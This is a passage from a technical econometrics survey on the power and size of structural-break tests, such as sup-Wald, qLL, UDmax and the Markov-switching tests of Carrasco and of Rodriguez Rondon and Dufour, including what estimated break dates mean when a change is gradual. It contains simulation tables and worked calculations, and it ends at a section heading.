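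| Correlation between neighbouring errors | sup-LM | sup-Wald | sup-Wald with Kejriwal's variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 14.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 20.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 44.0% | 2.0% |

With a correlation of 0.9 and twice as many observations, sup-Wald still rejects in 28% of samples. But over-rejection can hardly explain the statistic of 74.50 for the real interest rate, against a critical value of 8.85, because the correlation in that series is only about 0.63 even before allowing for breaks.

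### When one break is not enough

The sup-Wald test allows for a break at each candidate date and recomputes the residuals each time. At the true date of a single break, the residuals contain only noise, so the estimated variance and the bandwidth stay small. The shift still inflates the variance at other dates, but the test uses only the largest statistic across candidate dates.

This protection is incomplete if the series breaks twice, as in the earlier example of a temporary fall in inflation during the middle third of the sample. A model with a single break can remove only one of the two shifts, so the other remains in the residuals. The table gives typical statistics, with the long-run variance estimated at the tested dates.

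| Temporary fall in inflation | Best one-break statistic | Two-break statistic, divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.0 | 11 |
| 4 points | 5.4 | 44 |
| 8 points | 3.6 | 178 |
| 16 points | 2.3 | 711 |

The one-break statistic stays well below the critical value of 8.85, and it declines once the fall exceeds a few points. The two-break statistic grows without limit because two breaks at the right dates remove the shift from the residuals. UDmax would detect the change because it includes the two-break statistic.

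Perron and Yamamoto's theory supports this. They find that when the mean of a series shifts repeatedly by random amounts, the corrected sup-Wald test also loses all power if the shifts become large enough in a sample of fixed length. Their simulations do not show this loss, because the explanatory variable fluctuates and so the unexplained part of the change does too. This keeps the residual correlation below one and stops the bandwidth from growing indefinitely. Their simulation results may therefore be too favourable to sup-Wald for a series such as inflation, where the average shifts.

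Testing for one break is usually enough to detect a steady ramp. The sup-Wald statistic is about 50 for an 8-point ramp and 48 for a 16-point ramp.

### The dispute over small and large changes

The qLL test is nearly optimal by Elliott and Müller's criterion, yet it can have very low power against a change that is obvious in a plot. The optimality result doesn't rule this out because it covers only local alternatives. A shift of c/√T adds at most c²/(4T) to each autocovariance, and the bandwidth grows more slowly than T, so the total effect on the long-run variance estimate vanishes in large samples. All consistent estimates of the long-run variance then give the same power, whether they use residuals from a model with or without a break.

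Casini and Perron cite an earlier example from Vogelsang's simulations, where the power of the sup-LM test could fall to zero as a shift in the mean grew, even though Andrews proved that the sup-LM and sup-Wald tests have equal power against local alternatives.

Perron and Yamamoto prefer to hold the change fixed while the sample size T grows. With a correction for correlation and a single break, the sup-Wald statistic grows in proportion to T, but the qLL statistic grows only in proportion to T^(2/3). In a given sample, the qLL statistic stays bounded as the break gets larger, or falls towards zero if the break is in the mean. They conclude that researchers should stop using local alternatives to judge tests and should abandon every test that relies only on residuals from a constant-coefficient model, including CUSUM, LM and qLL.

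In defence of Elliott and Müller, their procedure works with any consistent estimate of the long-run variance, so an analyst can replace an estimate that a shift would inflate. A formal test is also most useful for small changes, because a 7-point jump in the real interest rate is obvious from a plot. But a better variance estimate cannot help when a lagged dependent variable has absorbed the shift, and a plot doesn't help much in a regression with several explanatory variables or when software screens hundreds of series.

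The fixed-change criterion can also mislead. In the static version, it ranks sup-Wald above qLL for large breaks, although both tests detect such breaks almost equally well in the simulations. Perron and Yamamoto acknowledge that this ranking would matter only if the test size were unrealistically small. Each criterion describes a different range of changes, and neither is a good enough reason on its own to choose a test.

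Dehling, Vogel and Wendler (2026), in *First versus full or first versus last*, find a milder case of the same disagreement. They study two tests for a change in the spread of a series. One compares the first part of the sample with the whole sample, and the other compares it with the remaining part. Under local theory the tests are equivalent, and with 4,000 observations and an 8% rise in the standard deviation, both have 79% power. With 60 observations and a doubling of the standard deviation, the first test has 70% power and the second 61%. If the standard deviation halves instead, the first has 65% and the second 71%. Their analysis of fixed changes correctly predicts which test has more power in each direction.

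### Estimating the noise when the mean may be moving

Allowing for a break protects power, but it makes sup-Wald reject too often when the errors are persistent. To correct this, Kejriwal computes the ordinary variance and the bandwidth from residuals that allow for a break, and the autocovariances from residuals that do not. The bandwidth then stays small after a large break. The resulting sup-Wald test rejects in 2% to 6% of samples when the mean is constant, as the size table shows. Its power does not fall as the break gets larger, except slightly when the errors are independent. The mean and exponential versions lose only a little power compared with the usual Wald tests, and the sup version loses more.

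Others recommend using residuals from the constant-coefficient model throughout. Abi Morshed, Andreou and Boldea (2016), in *Structural Break Tests Robust to Regression Misspecification*, say it is crucial to estimate the long-run variance over the full sample. Separate estimates before and after a candidate break date need separate bandwidths, which are very inaccurate when either subsample is short. Boldea and Hall also advise against variance estimates that allow for breaks, because these make the sup-Wald test reject too often in small samples. They recommend imposing constancy in the bootstrap for the same reason.

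This advice seems to contradict Perron and Yamamoto, but much depends on whether the test corrects for correlated errors. Boldea and Hall's bootstrap is for regressions with uncorrelated errors, so its variance estimate includes no autocovariances. As the shift grows, the Wald statistic therefore levels off near T, far above any usual critical value, and constant-coefficient residuals are fairly harmless. Abi Morshed and colleagues include autocovariances, with an automatic bandwidth, so their test is exposed to the full problem when a shift is large.

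Another approach removes slow movement in the mean before measuring the noise. *Tests for changing mean with monotonic power* does this with residuals from a nonparametric regression that tracks the mean as it changes. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) divides the sample into short blocks and compares the averages of adjacent blocks. If the mean drifts smoothly, it barely changes from one block to the next, so the differences between these averages are almost entirely noise.

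In the inflation example, the true long-run variance is 4. With blocks of five quarters, an 8-point ramp raises the block estimate only to about 4.4, compared with about 41 for the usual estimate. An 8-point jump at mid-sample affects one of the 19 differences and raises the block estimate to about 12, compared with about 190 for the usual estimate. *Difference-based covariance matrix estimate in time series nonparametric regression* applies differencing to regressions with changing coefficients and obtains a test with monotonic power. The earlier method it improves on was guaranteed only for changes that shrink as the sample grows.

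Casini, Deng and Perron (2024), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, show that the problem extends well beyond break tests. When the mean varies and the analyst ignores it, every estimated autocovariance is too high by an amount that does not fade at long lags. A series with short-lived correlation then appears to have a very long memory. Methods that use many lags are affected most, although other researchers had recommended them for their accurate size when the errors are persistent.

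In one simulation, Casini and colleagues compare two forecasting models over 200 periods, and one model becomes much worse for about a tenth of that time. The standard test of equal accuracy divides the average difference in losses by its estimated noise. With the usual variance estimates, the test's power eventually falls towards zero as the deterioration grows.

They solve this by estimating the autocovariances within short windows, using each window's own average, and then averaging the estimates across windows. A break affects only the few windows that contain it. With this "double-kernel" estimate, the power of the forecast test rises to one and stays there. The basic version can still reject too often when correlation is strong, so they also use a version that first filters out most of the correlation. This second version has accurate size in their simulations.

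Even a good estimate of the average noise may not be enough. *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) shows that the usual critical values are generally wrong if the long-run variance changes over the sample, because they are derived for noise that accumulates at a constant rate.

*Self-normalised change point tests that remain pivotal under non-stationarity* (2026) proposes a test that needs no bandwidth and whose critical values are valid in large samples even when the variance changes. In simulations with one form of changing mean, the new test's power rises steadily with the sample size, while a competing self-normalised test breaks down completely and a bootstrap test loses most of its power at sample sizes up to 200. But under one pattern of changing variance, the new test rejects a constant mean far too often with 100 observations, about the length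 of many quarterly series.

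## Why recurrent switches escape tests for lasting breaks

A one-break test can miss a temporary fall in inflation because the second shift undoes the first. When a parameter keeps moving back and forth, the shifts keep cancelling throughout the sample, and the test misses most of the signal even if the analyst knows exactly how noisy the data are.

### How alternating levels cancel

Suppose average inflation alternates between d points above and d points below its long-run level, in N blocks of equal length, where N is even. The path's variance is d² for any N. The accumulated deviation S(λ) rises to d/N by the end of the first block, returns to zero by the end of the second, and repeats this pattern, so its peaks are lower when there are more blocks.

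A break at λ captures S(λ)²/(λ(1 − λ)) of the variance. All the peaks have the same height, so the best date is the peak closest to either end of the sample, where λ(1 − λ) is smallest. At λ = 1/N, the break captures

(d/N)² / ((1/N)(1 − 1/N)) = d²/(N − 1)

A single break can explain all the variance of a parameter that switches once between two values. If the parameter instead alternates between those values over ten blocks of equal length, a single break can explain at most a ninth of the variance. To explain that much, the break must fall 10% or 90% of the way through the sample, and 15% trimming excludes both dates.

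The table below applies this to 100 quarters with a noise standard deviation of 2 points and d = 1.41. The available signal, T·d²/σ², is 50 in every row, so an analyst who knew which quarters belonged to which level would almost certainly detect the difference.

| Blocks | Quarters per block | Best noncentrality, any date | Best noncentrality, 15% trimming | Chance that the statistic at that trimmed date exceeds 8.85 |
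|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | over 99% |
| 4 | 25 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 87% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 8% |
| 20 | 5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2% |

The sup-Wald test's power is somewhat higher than the values in the last column because other dates can also produce a large statistic. The test still performs well with three switches in 25 years and very badly with nine.

A longer sample makes recurrent switches harder for these tests to detect if the blocks stay the same length. With 400 quarters and ten-quarter blocks, the largest noncentrality after trimming falls from 2.4 to about 0.9, even though the available signal rises from 50 to 200. For a lasting break, the noncentrality would have quadrupled.

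The qLL test loses less power because it responds to waves of many lengths. With signs reversed, it rejects when its statistic exceeds the critical value of 8.36. With the true noise variance, the statistic averages about 28 for four blocks, 10.4 for ten and 6.1 for twenty. But the switches raise the residual variance from 4 to 6, and using this higher figure lowers the ten-block average to 6.9, below the critical value. Correcting for serial correlation lowers it further.

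### What more breaks recover

With 15% trimming, a test can fit at most five breaks, which is enough for a path of six flat blocks of about 17 quarters but not for one of ten blocks of ten. Each segment must last at least 15 quarters, so in the ten-block path every segment mixes high and low quarters, and no admissible set of breaks can capture more than a ninth of the path's variance.

Allowing shorter segments doesn't solve the problem for UDmax. Nine breaks at the true dates capture all 50 units of signal, but the test divides its statistic by the number of breaks. This leaves 5.6, the same as a single break would capture without trimming. Sampling noise adds about 1, so the statistic at the true dates is typically 6.6. The critical value is about 8.9 with the usual trimming, and it rises when segments can be shorter. WDmax should do better because it gives more weight than UDmax to statistics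 for many breaks.

The sequential procedure can stop at zero breaks when a second shift undoes the first. In the example of a 1-point fall during the middle third of the sample, the sample would have to span roughly 640 quarters for the Wald statistic at the best single date to have an even chance of exceeding 8.85, and about 300 quarters for the two-break statistic at the true dates to have an even chance of exceeding the UDmax critical value.

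Asymptotic theory does little to show that tests for lasting breaks can miss recurrent switches. As Casini and Perron explain, if a model with one break is fitted to data with several, in large samples it will locate the break that most reduces the squared residuals. The analyst can then find the others one at a time. This is correct if the segments lengthen with the sample, because even the weak signal from a temporary fall eventually becomes strong. Bai and Perron (2012), in *Multiple Structural Change Models*, acknowledge that their earlier results were solely asymptotic, and use simulations to study how the tests and the estimated number of breaks behave in finite samples. The theory does not cover a series that keeps switching every few years, however large the sample, because the segments do not lengthen.

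An analyst who suspects that the parameter returns to an old value can build this into the test. Casini and Perron describe models with fewer distinct states than segments, and say that valid restrictions of this kind make tests more powerful. In the middle-third example, if the analyst knows both dates, a test that lets all three segments have different averages has 55% power. Requiring the last segment to have the same average as the first raises this to 66%, because the critical value no longer has to allow for a difference that does not exist. The gain is larger with more segments, but the analyst still has to find the dates, and the minimum segment length still applies.

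### When the switches are random

High- and low-inflation regimes cancel out more completely when they alternate in regular blocks than when they follow a Markov chain. Stays in a Markov chain have random lengths, so one half of the sample may by chance contain more high-inflation quarters than the other, and a break test can detect this imbalance.

Let each state continue with probability 0.9, so that a stay averages ten quarters, and keep the two levels at 1.41 points above and below the long-run average. The correlation between the states in neighbouring quarters is ρ = 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and it is 0.8^j for quarters j apart. Adding up these correlations shows that in a long sample, the average noncentrality at any fixed candidate date is

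(d²/σ²)·(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 0.5 × 9 = 4.5

At mid-sample the noncentrality averages about 4 with 100 quarters, and its average never exceeds 4.5 however many quarters the analyst collects. The sample length T drops out of the formula because the two sides of any candidate date have the same long-run average. More data brings the two measured averages closer together as fast as it reduces the noise in them. For a lasting break of the same size at mid-sample, the noncentrality is 50 with 100 quarters and 500 with 1,000.

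The remaining 4.5 also disappears if the analyst estimates the long-run variance correctly. The switches make the series serially correlated, which raises its long-run variance from 4 to 4 + 2 × 9 = 22. Standardized with this variance, the partial sums of the residuals have the same large-sample distribution as if the mean were constant, so the test rejects in 5% of samples.

Carrasco (2002) shows in *Misspecified Structural Change, Threshold, and Markov-switching models* that tests for structural change have no power against data from a Markov-switching model or a threshold model, in which the coefficient depends on whether an observed variable is above some level. A later paper by Carrasco extends this result to any stationary process, one whose statistical behaviour is the same in every period. The extended result applies to the CUSUM, sup and exponential tests, and to Carrasco's own trend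 test.

Such a test can still reject often, even though it has "no power". If the analyst ignores serial correlation, the test divides by the ordinary variance of 6 instead of 22, which makes its statistic about 3.7 times too large. In large samples, the sup-Wald test then rejects in roughly 70% of cases. Carrasco warns that failing to account for serial correlation can lead to wrong conclusions about stability. Here the rejection looks correct because the parameter did change, but a one-break test models the change as a lasting shift to a new level. A forecaster who believed this would discard the older data and expect the latest level to continue. More data would not correct the mistake, because the rejection rate settles near 70% and does not approach 5% or 100%.

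The result also depends on how long each regime lasts relative to the sample. If regimes last 50 quarters on average, a sample of 100 quarters may contain one or two switches, and a break test can detect them as easily as any other break, even though the process is Markov switching.

### Using an observed variable to reveal the state

Carrasco's 2002 paper also shows that tests designed for threshold models have power against both Markov switching and structural breaks. Carrasco therefore recommends testing parameter constancy against a threshold alternative as a robust way to detect instability.

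The later paper shows how to do this without searching over thresholds. In a threshold model, the additional regressor is x_t multiplied by a step that equals 1 when an observed variable u_t exceeds the threshold. Averaging this step over all possible thresholds gives F(u_t), where F is a distribution function the analyst chooses. The analyst adds x_t·F(u_t) to the regression and compares the test statistic with an ordinary chi-squared critical value. The same averaging produced t/T in Carrasco's trend test, but here the additional regressor depends on an observed variable instead of time.

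For inflation, u_t could be last quarter's inflation. If it was high, the economy was probably in its high-inflation state and probably still is. In the ten-block example, the rank of last quarter's inflation among all quarters has a correlation of about 0.27 with current inflation. With 100 quarters, a test of that relation has a power of roughly 77%, whereas the test statistic at the best single break date had an 8% chance of exceeding its critical value. Comparing neighbouring quarters works because it doesn't average over long stretches in which the two states cancel out.

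But ordinary serial correlation produces the same relation. An analyst can allow for this by adding last quarter's inflation to the regression, but then the test can use only whatever nonlinear relation remains, which may be weak. A threshold test also reacts to a lasting break, so a forecaster who rejects constancy with it still doesn't know whether the old level will return. Carrasco's recommendation is good advice for checking whether a constant linear model is adequate, but it is less useful for choosing a replacement.

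### Whether this is a failure

Elliott and Müller would reply that they deliberately designed their test to detect lasting change. Under recurrent switching, inflation still moves around its full-sample average, so a test of whether that level has changed should treat the switches as noise and not reject because of them.

This is a good defence of the test, but people often report a non-rejection as "no evidence of parameter instability", which is more than the test can support. The parameter may have been constant, or it may have moved ten times and come back. The two cases require different forecasts for the next few quarters, as Hamilton showed with his model, and different estimates of risk. The defence is also weaker for parameters that return slowly, because no sharp line separates a long temporary change from a permanent one.

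### Coefficients that return to a mean

A predictive regression uses a variable such as the dividend yield to forecast the next month's stock return, and the variable's coefficient may be zero most of the time. *Testing for Parameter Instability in Predictive Regression Models* (Georgiev, Harvey and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that the dividend yield and interest rate spreads predict returns only during recessions. It also cites work that finds short "pockets" of predictability.

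They apply the sup-F and Nyblom tests to a coefficient that follows

β_t = β + b·s_t, with s_t = (1 − c/T)·s_(t−1) + a random step

If c = 0, s_t is a random walk. If c is positive, the coefficient tends to return to β over on the order of T/c periods, or about five years with 600 months of data and c = 10. Georgiev and colleagues obtain critical values from a bootstrap that holds the predictor fixed and allows the error variance to change. They report that the tests are powerful against both this kind of coefficient change and abrupt breaks, and that the Nyblom version seems the more useful in practice.

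This does not contradict Carrasco, because the assumed speed of return falls as the sample gets longer, so the coefficient makes only a few excursions however much data there is. In the formula for random switches, the factor (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) is about 2T/c here, which grows with the sample, as it does for a lasting break. Predictability that appears in recessions and disappears a year later changes much faster, so these results are a poor guide to how often the tests would find it.

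*Testing for Stationary or Persistent Coefficient Randomness in Predictive Regressions* (Nishi, 2024) compares the slow and fast cases. An alternative to Nyblom's test uses the squared residuals. A fluctuating coefficient on a predictor x adds an error of b·s_t·x_(t−1) to the regression, which is larger when the predictor is far from zero. The alternative test therefore regresses the squared residuals on x_(t−1) and its square, and checks whether either term helps explain them. It does not require the coefficient to stay high or low for any length of time.

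The table shows how the smallest detectable fluctuation shrinks with the sample size.

| Behaviour of the coefficient | Nyblom's test | Squared-residual test |
|---|---|---|
| Returns quickly to its mean | T^(−1/2) | T^(−3/4) |
| Random walk, or nearly | T^(−3/2) | T^(−5/4) |

With 16 times as much data, Nyblom's test can detect fluctuations a quarter as large in a quickly reverting coefficient, while the squared-residual test can detect fluctuations an eighth as large. When the coefficient is close to a random walk, Nyblom's test gains more sensitivity from the extra data than the squared-residual test does.

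Nyblom's test has a rate of T^(−1/2) in the first row, rather than the "no power" of Carrasco's theorem, because of the predictor. Nishi assumes that x behaves almost like a random walk, so its typical size grows like √T, and a given fluctuation in its coefficient affects returns more as the sample grows. With a predictor of stable size, all four rates lose a factor of T^(−1/2). A longer sample would then not help Nyblom's test when the coefficient reverts quickly, and the squared-residual test would detect changes of order T^(−1/4).

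Nishi suggests adding or multiplying the two statistics, since analysts rarely know how persistent the coefficient is. Applied to US stock returns, the tests mostly reverse the conclusions of an earlier study, which judged stability from coefficients estimated in short moving windows without correcting for the number of tests. However, Nishi points out that if an intercept fluctuates and quickly returns, the fluctuation becomes part of the error. Because an intercept does not multiply a predictor whose size varies, the squared residuals contain no pattern to detect. Average inflation is such an intercept, so a test for switches in it has to use the order in which high and low residuals occur.

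### Tests designed for switching

A natural test for regime switches fits a constant model and a two-state model and compares their likelihoods. Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana (2025), in *The information matrix test for Markov switching autoregressive models*, call classical tests for the number of states "a devilish problem". Rodriguez Rondon and Dufour (2026), in *MSTest*, list several difficulties, drawing on Hansen's work. If there is only one state, the second state's mean and the switching probabilities have no meaning, so the likelihood is flat in those directions. Its slope can also be zero at the constant model, the probabilities may lie at 0 or 1, and the likelihood often has several peaks. The usual chi-squared critical values are therefore invalid.

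The zero slope also explains why recurrent switches are hard to detect even with the best test. Let inflation in quarter t be μ + d·s_t + e_t, where s_t is unobserved and equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. For small d, the log-likelihood gains a term proportional to d and one proportional to d². The first term is zero because it multiplies each residual by the average value of s_t, which is zero. For a lasting break at a known date, the analyst knows the sign of s_t in each period, and the term proportional to d provides all the evidence.

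Only the d² term remains for unobserved switches. It is

(d²/(2σ⁴))·[ Σ (e_t² − σ²) + 2·Σ ρ^(t−s)·e_t·e_s ], where the second sum is over all pairs with s < t

The first sum is zero once the analyst has estimated σ² from the same residuals, so the evidence lies in the products of residuals from different dates. If the residuals stay positive for a while and then negative for a while, these products are mostly positive. Over T periods, their signal grows in proportion to T·d² and their noise in proportion to √T·σ², so the ratio of signal to noise stays the same if d shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4). Carrasco and Hu (2004), in *Optimal test for Markov switching*, prove that no test can detect switches that shrink at the usual rate of T^(−1/2).

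Quadrupling the sample reduces the smallest detectable switch by only 29%, compared with 50% for a lasting break. Halving it requires 16 times as much data, so an analyst with 25 years of quarterly observations would need 400 years of them. Much of the difficulty of detecting frequent switches would therefore remain even if analysts stopped using break tests.

Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger (2014), in *Optimal Test for Markov Switching Parameters*, base their test on the d² term and prove that it maximises a weighted average of power in large samples. It requires only the constant model. For a series without lagged terms, the steps are:

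1. Fit the constant model and keep the residuals ê_t.
2. Choose a trial value of ρ. At each date, multiply ê_t by the weighted sum of past residuals, ρ·ê_(t−1) + ρ²·ê_(t−2) + …, and add up the results.
3. Divide by an estimate of the sum's standard deviation. Set the result to zero if it is negative, then square it and halve it.
4. Repeat for other values of ρ. The supTS statistic is the largest value, and the expTS statistic is an exponential average.

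*Supplement to "Optimal Test for Markov Switching Parameters"* (Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger, 2014) gives a 5% critical value of 2.45 for supTS when ρ ranges from −0.7 to 0.7. If ρ were known, the critical value would be only 1.35, so searching over ρ raises it, as searching over break dates does. The test is not limited to two states or to Markov chains. *Misspecified Markov Switching Model* (Shin, 2009) shows that the test generally keeps some power when changes in the parameter are related to the errors.

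In this simple case, supTS is essentially a test for serial correlation. To separate switching from ordinary persistence, the analyst adds lagged values to the model, but the lags may then explain the pattern that the test is looking for. The supplement's formulas make it possible to calculate how much is left. With one lag whose coefficient is φ, the share of the statistic's variance that the lag cannot explain is

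(ρ − φ)²/(1 − ρφ)²

If φ equals ρ, nothing is left, so the test has no power to detect a small switch in the mean. With φ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, 58% is left.

Rodriguez Rondon and Dufour (2026), in *Monte Carlo Likelihood-Ratio Tests for Markov Switching Models*, return to the likelihood ratio but avoid large-sample theory. They fit the constant and switching models to the data, then simulate 99 samples from the fitted constant model and compute the same ratio for each. To get the p-value, they count the simulated ratios above the actual one, add one, and divide by 100. This "local" version relies on the estimated parameters being close to the truth. A "maximised" version repeats the simulation for other parameter values and keeps the highest p-value, which guarantees that the test's size does not exceed 5% if the constant model's form and error distribution are right. Both versions can also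 test two states against three.

### How much power the switching tests have

Rodriguez Rondon and Dufour simulated a series that depends on its own previous value and whose mean switches between two values two noise standard deviations apart. The table compares the local likelihood-ratio test, supTS, and a test from *Identification-robust moment-based tests for Markov-switching in autoregressive models* that checks whether the residuals look like a mixture of two normal distributions. All three have a size close to 5%.

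| Chance of staying in each state | Lag coefficient φ | Likelihood ratio, T = 100 | Likelihood ratio, T = 500 | supTS, T = 100 | supTS, T = 500 | Moments, T = 100 | Moments, T = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 60% | 98% | 36% | 97% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 15% | 44% | 6% | 6% | 15% | 42% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 25% | 93% | 8% | 11% | 15% | 71% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.9 | 21% | 75% | 6% | 24% | 14% | 40% |

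With 100 observations and φ = 0.1, a lasting break of this size at mid-sample would be easy to detect. Yet even the best of these tests misses the recurrent switches in 40% of such samples. In the other three designs, the best test misses them in most samples of the same length.

The supTS results follow the formula for the unexplained share fairly well. The shares are 58%, 13%, 10% and 61% from the top row to the bottom, and the test does best in the first row and badly in the second and third. It is weak in the fourth row despite the high share, probably because the signal is also proportional to (1 − φ)², which is only 0.01 when φ = 0.9. A test that is optimal in Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger's sense can therefore have almost no power in a realistic model.

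The moment test fails in the first row for a different reason. It ignores the order of the observations, and an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same variance has no skewness and looks fairly normal. The paper that introduced the test describes its power as "very respectable" compared with that of Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger's tests, which is fair for the other three rows but not for this one.

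The likelihood-ratio test has the highest power in every row, but the comparison somewhat favours it. The simulated data come from the same two-state model with normal errors that the test fits, and the supTS search stops at ρ = 0.7, below the true value of 0.8 in the first two rows. The maximised version has reliable size in small samples but somewhat less power. In the second row, it detects switching in only 7.5% of samples with 100 observations.

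Switches are easier to detect when the noise changes too. If its standard deviation doubles in the second state, the power of the likelihood-ratio test with 100 observations rises from 60% to 81% in the first design, and the power of supTS rises from 36% to 74%. A rejection is then harder to interpret, though, because the test may be detecting mainly the change in variance.

In their supplement, for example, Carrasco and colleagues fit a two-state model to US output growth from 1952 to 2010 and let both the mean and the variance switch. The means differ by only 0.10 percentage points a quarter, with a standard error of 0.23, but the variances differ greatly. The states last an estimated 23 and 30 quarters on average. They are not the recessions and expansions for which Hamilton designed the model, and such long durations could equally reflect a few lasting changes in volatility, such as the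 Great Moderation. Rodriguez Rondon and Dufour find support for three states in US output growth, which may be needed to represent both recessions and the change in volatility.

A two-state model can also reveal behavior that a constant model misses. Carrasco and Hu regressed US stock prices on dividends and examined the residuals, which would drift without limit if prices had permanently diverged from dividends. A constant model suggested that the residuals did not drift, which an analyst might take as evidence against bubbles. But the switching test strongly rejected the constant model, and the fitted two-state model alternated between a state in which the residuals drifted freely and one in which they returned toward zero. One would expect this pattern from bubbles that repeatedly form and collapse.

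## What estimated break dates mean when the change was gradual

When a break test rejects constancy, analysts usually estimate the date of the break and look for an event that explains it. The date has a clear meaning if the parameter jumped, but the same procedure also produces a date, and sometimes several, if the parameter drifted.

### Why a rejection does not reveal the shape of the change

As Elliott and Müller caution, a rejection by a one-break test is little evidence that there was only one break, because such a test responds in much the same way to many kinds of change. The 2-point ramp over 100 quarters, for example, is hard to distinguish from a step. The best single step captures three quarters of the ramp's signal, so the signal available for detecting a change is 8.33, but only 2.08 is available for distinguishing the ramp from a step. Even an analyst who knew which step to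 compare with the ramp would find a significant difference in just 30% of samples. Distinguishing the shapes as reliably as one can detect the change would take four times as much data.

Elliott and Müller make an exception for large breaks, which Bai and Perron's methods can count and locate. Large drifts are also easier to recognise. If inflation rises by 6.3 points instead of 2, the signal that separates the ramp from a step is about 21, and an analyst will nearly always see that one step fits badly. But break-test software will then add a second step instead of fitting a ramp.

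Choosing the break date from history doesn't solve the problem. Boldea and Hall mention a study that asked whether the Federal Reserve set interest rates differently under different chairmen, and caution that a significant result at a chosen date may reflect a change at another. Under the 2-point ramp, a chairman who took office a quarter of the way through the sample would seem to have changed average inflation in 58% of samples, although inflation rose at the same pace before and after.

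Climate researchers face this problem when they ask whether global warming has sped up. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves that if the rate of warming rises continuously, a test for a break in the trend will, in a long enough record, reject the null hypothesis of no break and return a break date, even though no abrupt change occurred on that date. The paper therefore tests for a curved trend directly and finds acceleration in all five major temperature datasets for 1970–2025.

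Vera-Valdés also reports dates, but these mark when the record became long enough to detect acceleration, not when acceleration began. The dates are mid-2023 for one dataset, late 2023 for another, and mid-2024 for a third. In the other two datasets, the record is not yet long enough. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. The two main curves that Vera-Valdés fits have a correlation of 0.97 once the straight-line trend is removed, yet they imply different amounts of warming by 2050.

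### Where the estimated date falls

The single step that best fits a linear ramp is at the midpoint of the sample, so the estimated break date depends on when the data start and end. If inflation rises steadily from 1960 to 2000, the estimated break will tend to fall near 1980. If the rise continues and the analyst extends the data to 2020, the estimate will move to about 1990.

The estimated date is also imprecise, because a step a quarter of the way through the ramp fits three-quarters as well as one at the midpoint. For the 6.3-point ramp over 100 quarters, the estimated date falls between about quarter 29 and quarter 71 in 90% of samples, according to a large-sample approximation. If inflation had instead jumped by 6.3 points at the midpoint, the estimate would be exactly right in about 88% of samples.

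The usual confidence interval does not reflect this imprecision. Bai's 1997 formula calculates its width from the estimated jump size and the noise, assuming the change was a jump. For the 6.3-point ramp, it gives a 90% interval of only about four quarters on each side of the estimate. More data makes the mismatch worse. If a ramp of the same height is spread over eight times as many quarters, the range of likely dates becomes four times as wide in quarters, while the interval stays about the same.

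### How many breaks a ramp produces

Fitting m equally spaced breaks captures 1 − 1/(m + 1)² of a ramp's variance. The sequential procedure then tests for one more break inside each segment. Half of a ramp has half the observations and half the rise, so the test's noncentrality is ½ × (½)² = 1/8 of its value for the whole ramp. Each further halving divides it by eight.

For the 6.3-point ramp, T·δ²/σ² is 1,000, and the noncentrality falls from 62.5 for the whole sample to 7.8 for each half and about 1 for each quarter. The table also includes the case of three equal segments.

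| Breaks already fitted | Share of the ramp's variance captured | Noncentrality of one more break, within each segment | Approximate 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 62.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 75% | 7.8 | 10 |
| 2 | 89% | 2.3 | 11 |
| 3 | 94% | 1.0 | 12 |

The first break is almost certain to be significant. A second often is too, because the test takes the largest statistic over many dates in both halves of the sample. A third is less likely, so the procedure usually reports one or two breaks.

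If the total rise stays the same, every noncentrality in the table grows in proportion to the sample size. With eight times as many observations, four segments have the same noncentrality that two had before, so the procedure will tend to report about twice as many segments, up to the limit set by the minimum segment length.

Boldea and Hall note that even when the breaks are real, the procedure finds the right number in large samples only if the significance level of each test shrinks towards zero. A ramp has no right number of breaks, so a stricter level only means that the procedure needs more data to add the next step.

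A step function can still summarize a ramp well, but its last step is a poor estimate of the parameter's current value. With one break fitted to the 6.3-point ramp, the average over the last segment is 1.6 points below the level inflation has reached by the end of the sample. With two breaks, it is about 1 point below.

### Real breaks mixed with drift

A parameter may also drift and jump in the same sample. Nishi simulates this case with a regression on one explanatory variable and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient follows a smooth path that rises by 2 over the sample, with a temporary hump of height 1 in the middle. With 100 observations, it also jumps up by about 2.5 at 30% of the way through the sample and down by about 3.8 at 70%. The jumps are somewhat smaller in larger samples, while the smooth path stays the same.

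The table shows how many breaks Bai and Perron's sequential procedure found in 2,000 replications, and how often an alternative, the LWZ criterion, found exactly two. LWZ chooses the number of breaks that fits best after a heavy penalty for each break.

| Observations | Sequential: none | Sequential: exactly two | Sequential: more than two | LWZ: exactly two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 61% | 26% | 99.6% |
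| 200 | 0.4% | 62% | 38% | 99.5% |
| 400 | 0% | 36% | 64% | 99.5% |
| 800 | 0% | 7% | 93% | 97% |

With 100 observations, the sequential procedure never stopped at exactly one break. When it failed, it probably did so at the first test, because the downward jump partly cancels the upward one. With more data, the main error becomes finding too many breaks, as in the staircase calculation.

LWZ's heavy penalty can cause it to miss real breaks, which limits it as a solution here. When Nishi used smaller jumps and a smooth path made of several waves, LWZ found fewer than two breaks in 38% of samples with 100 observations and 26% with 200, compared with 7% and under 1% for the sequential procedure. When the drift was a random walk and the jumps were small, LWZ missed at least one break in 17% of samples even with 800 observations.

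Nishi concludes that break tests are probably unsuitable for finding abrupt breaks mixed with smooth change, and warns against using them to split a sample before estimating a smooth path within each part. The tests did mostly find the real breaks. In the first design, the sequential procedure placed a break within 4% of the sample length of the two true dates in 83% and 87% of samples with 100 observations, respectively, and in nearly all samples with 800. But the warning is sound, because an analyst who sees three or four estimated breaks cannot tell which two are real.

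### Trend productivity growth in 15 countries
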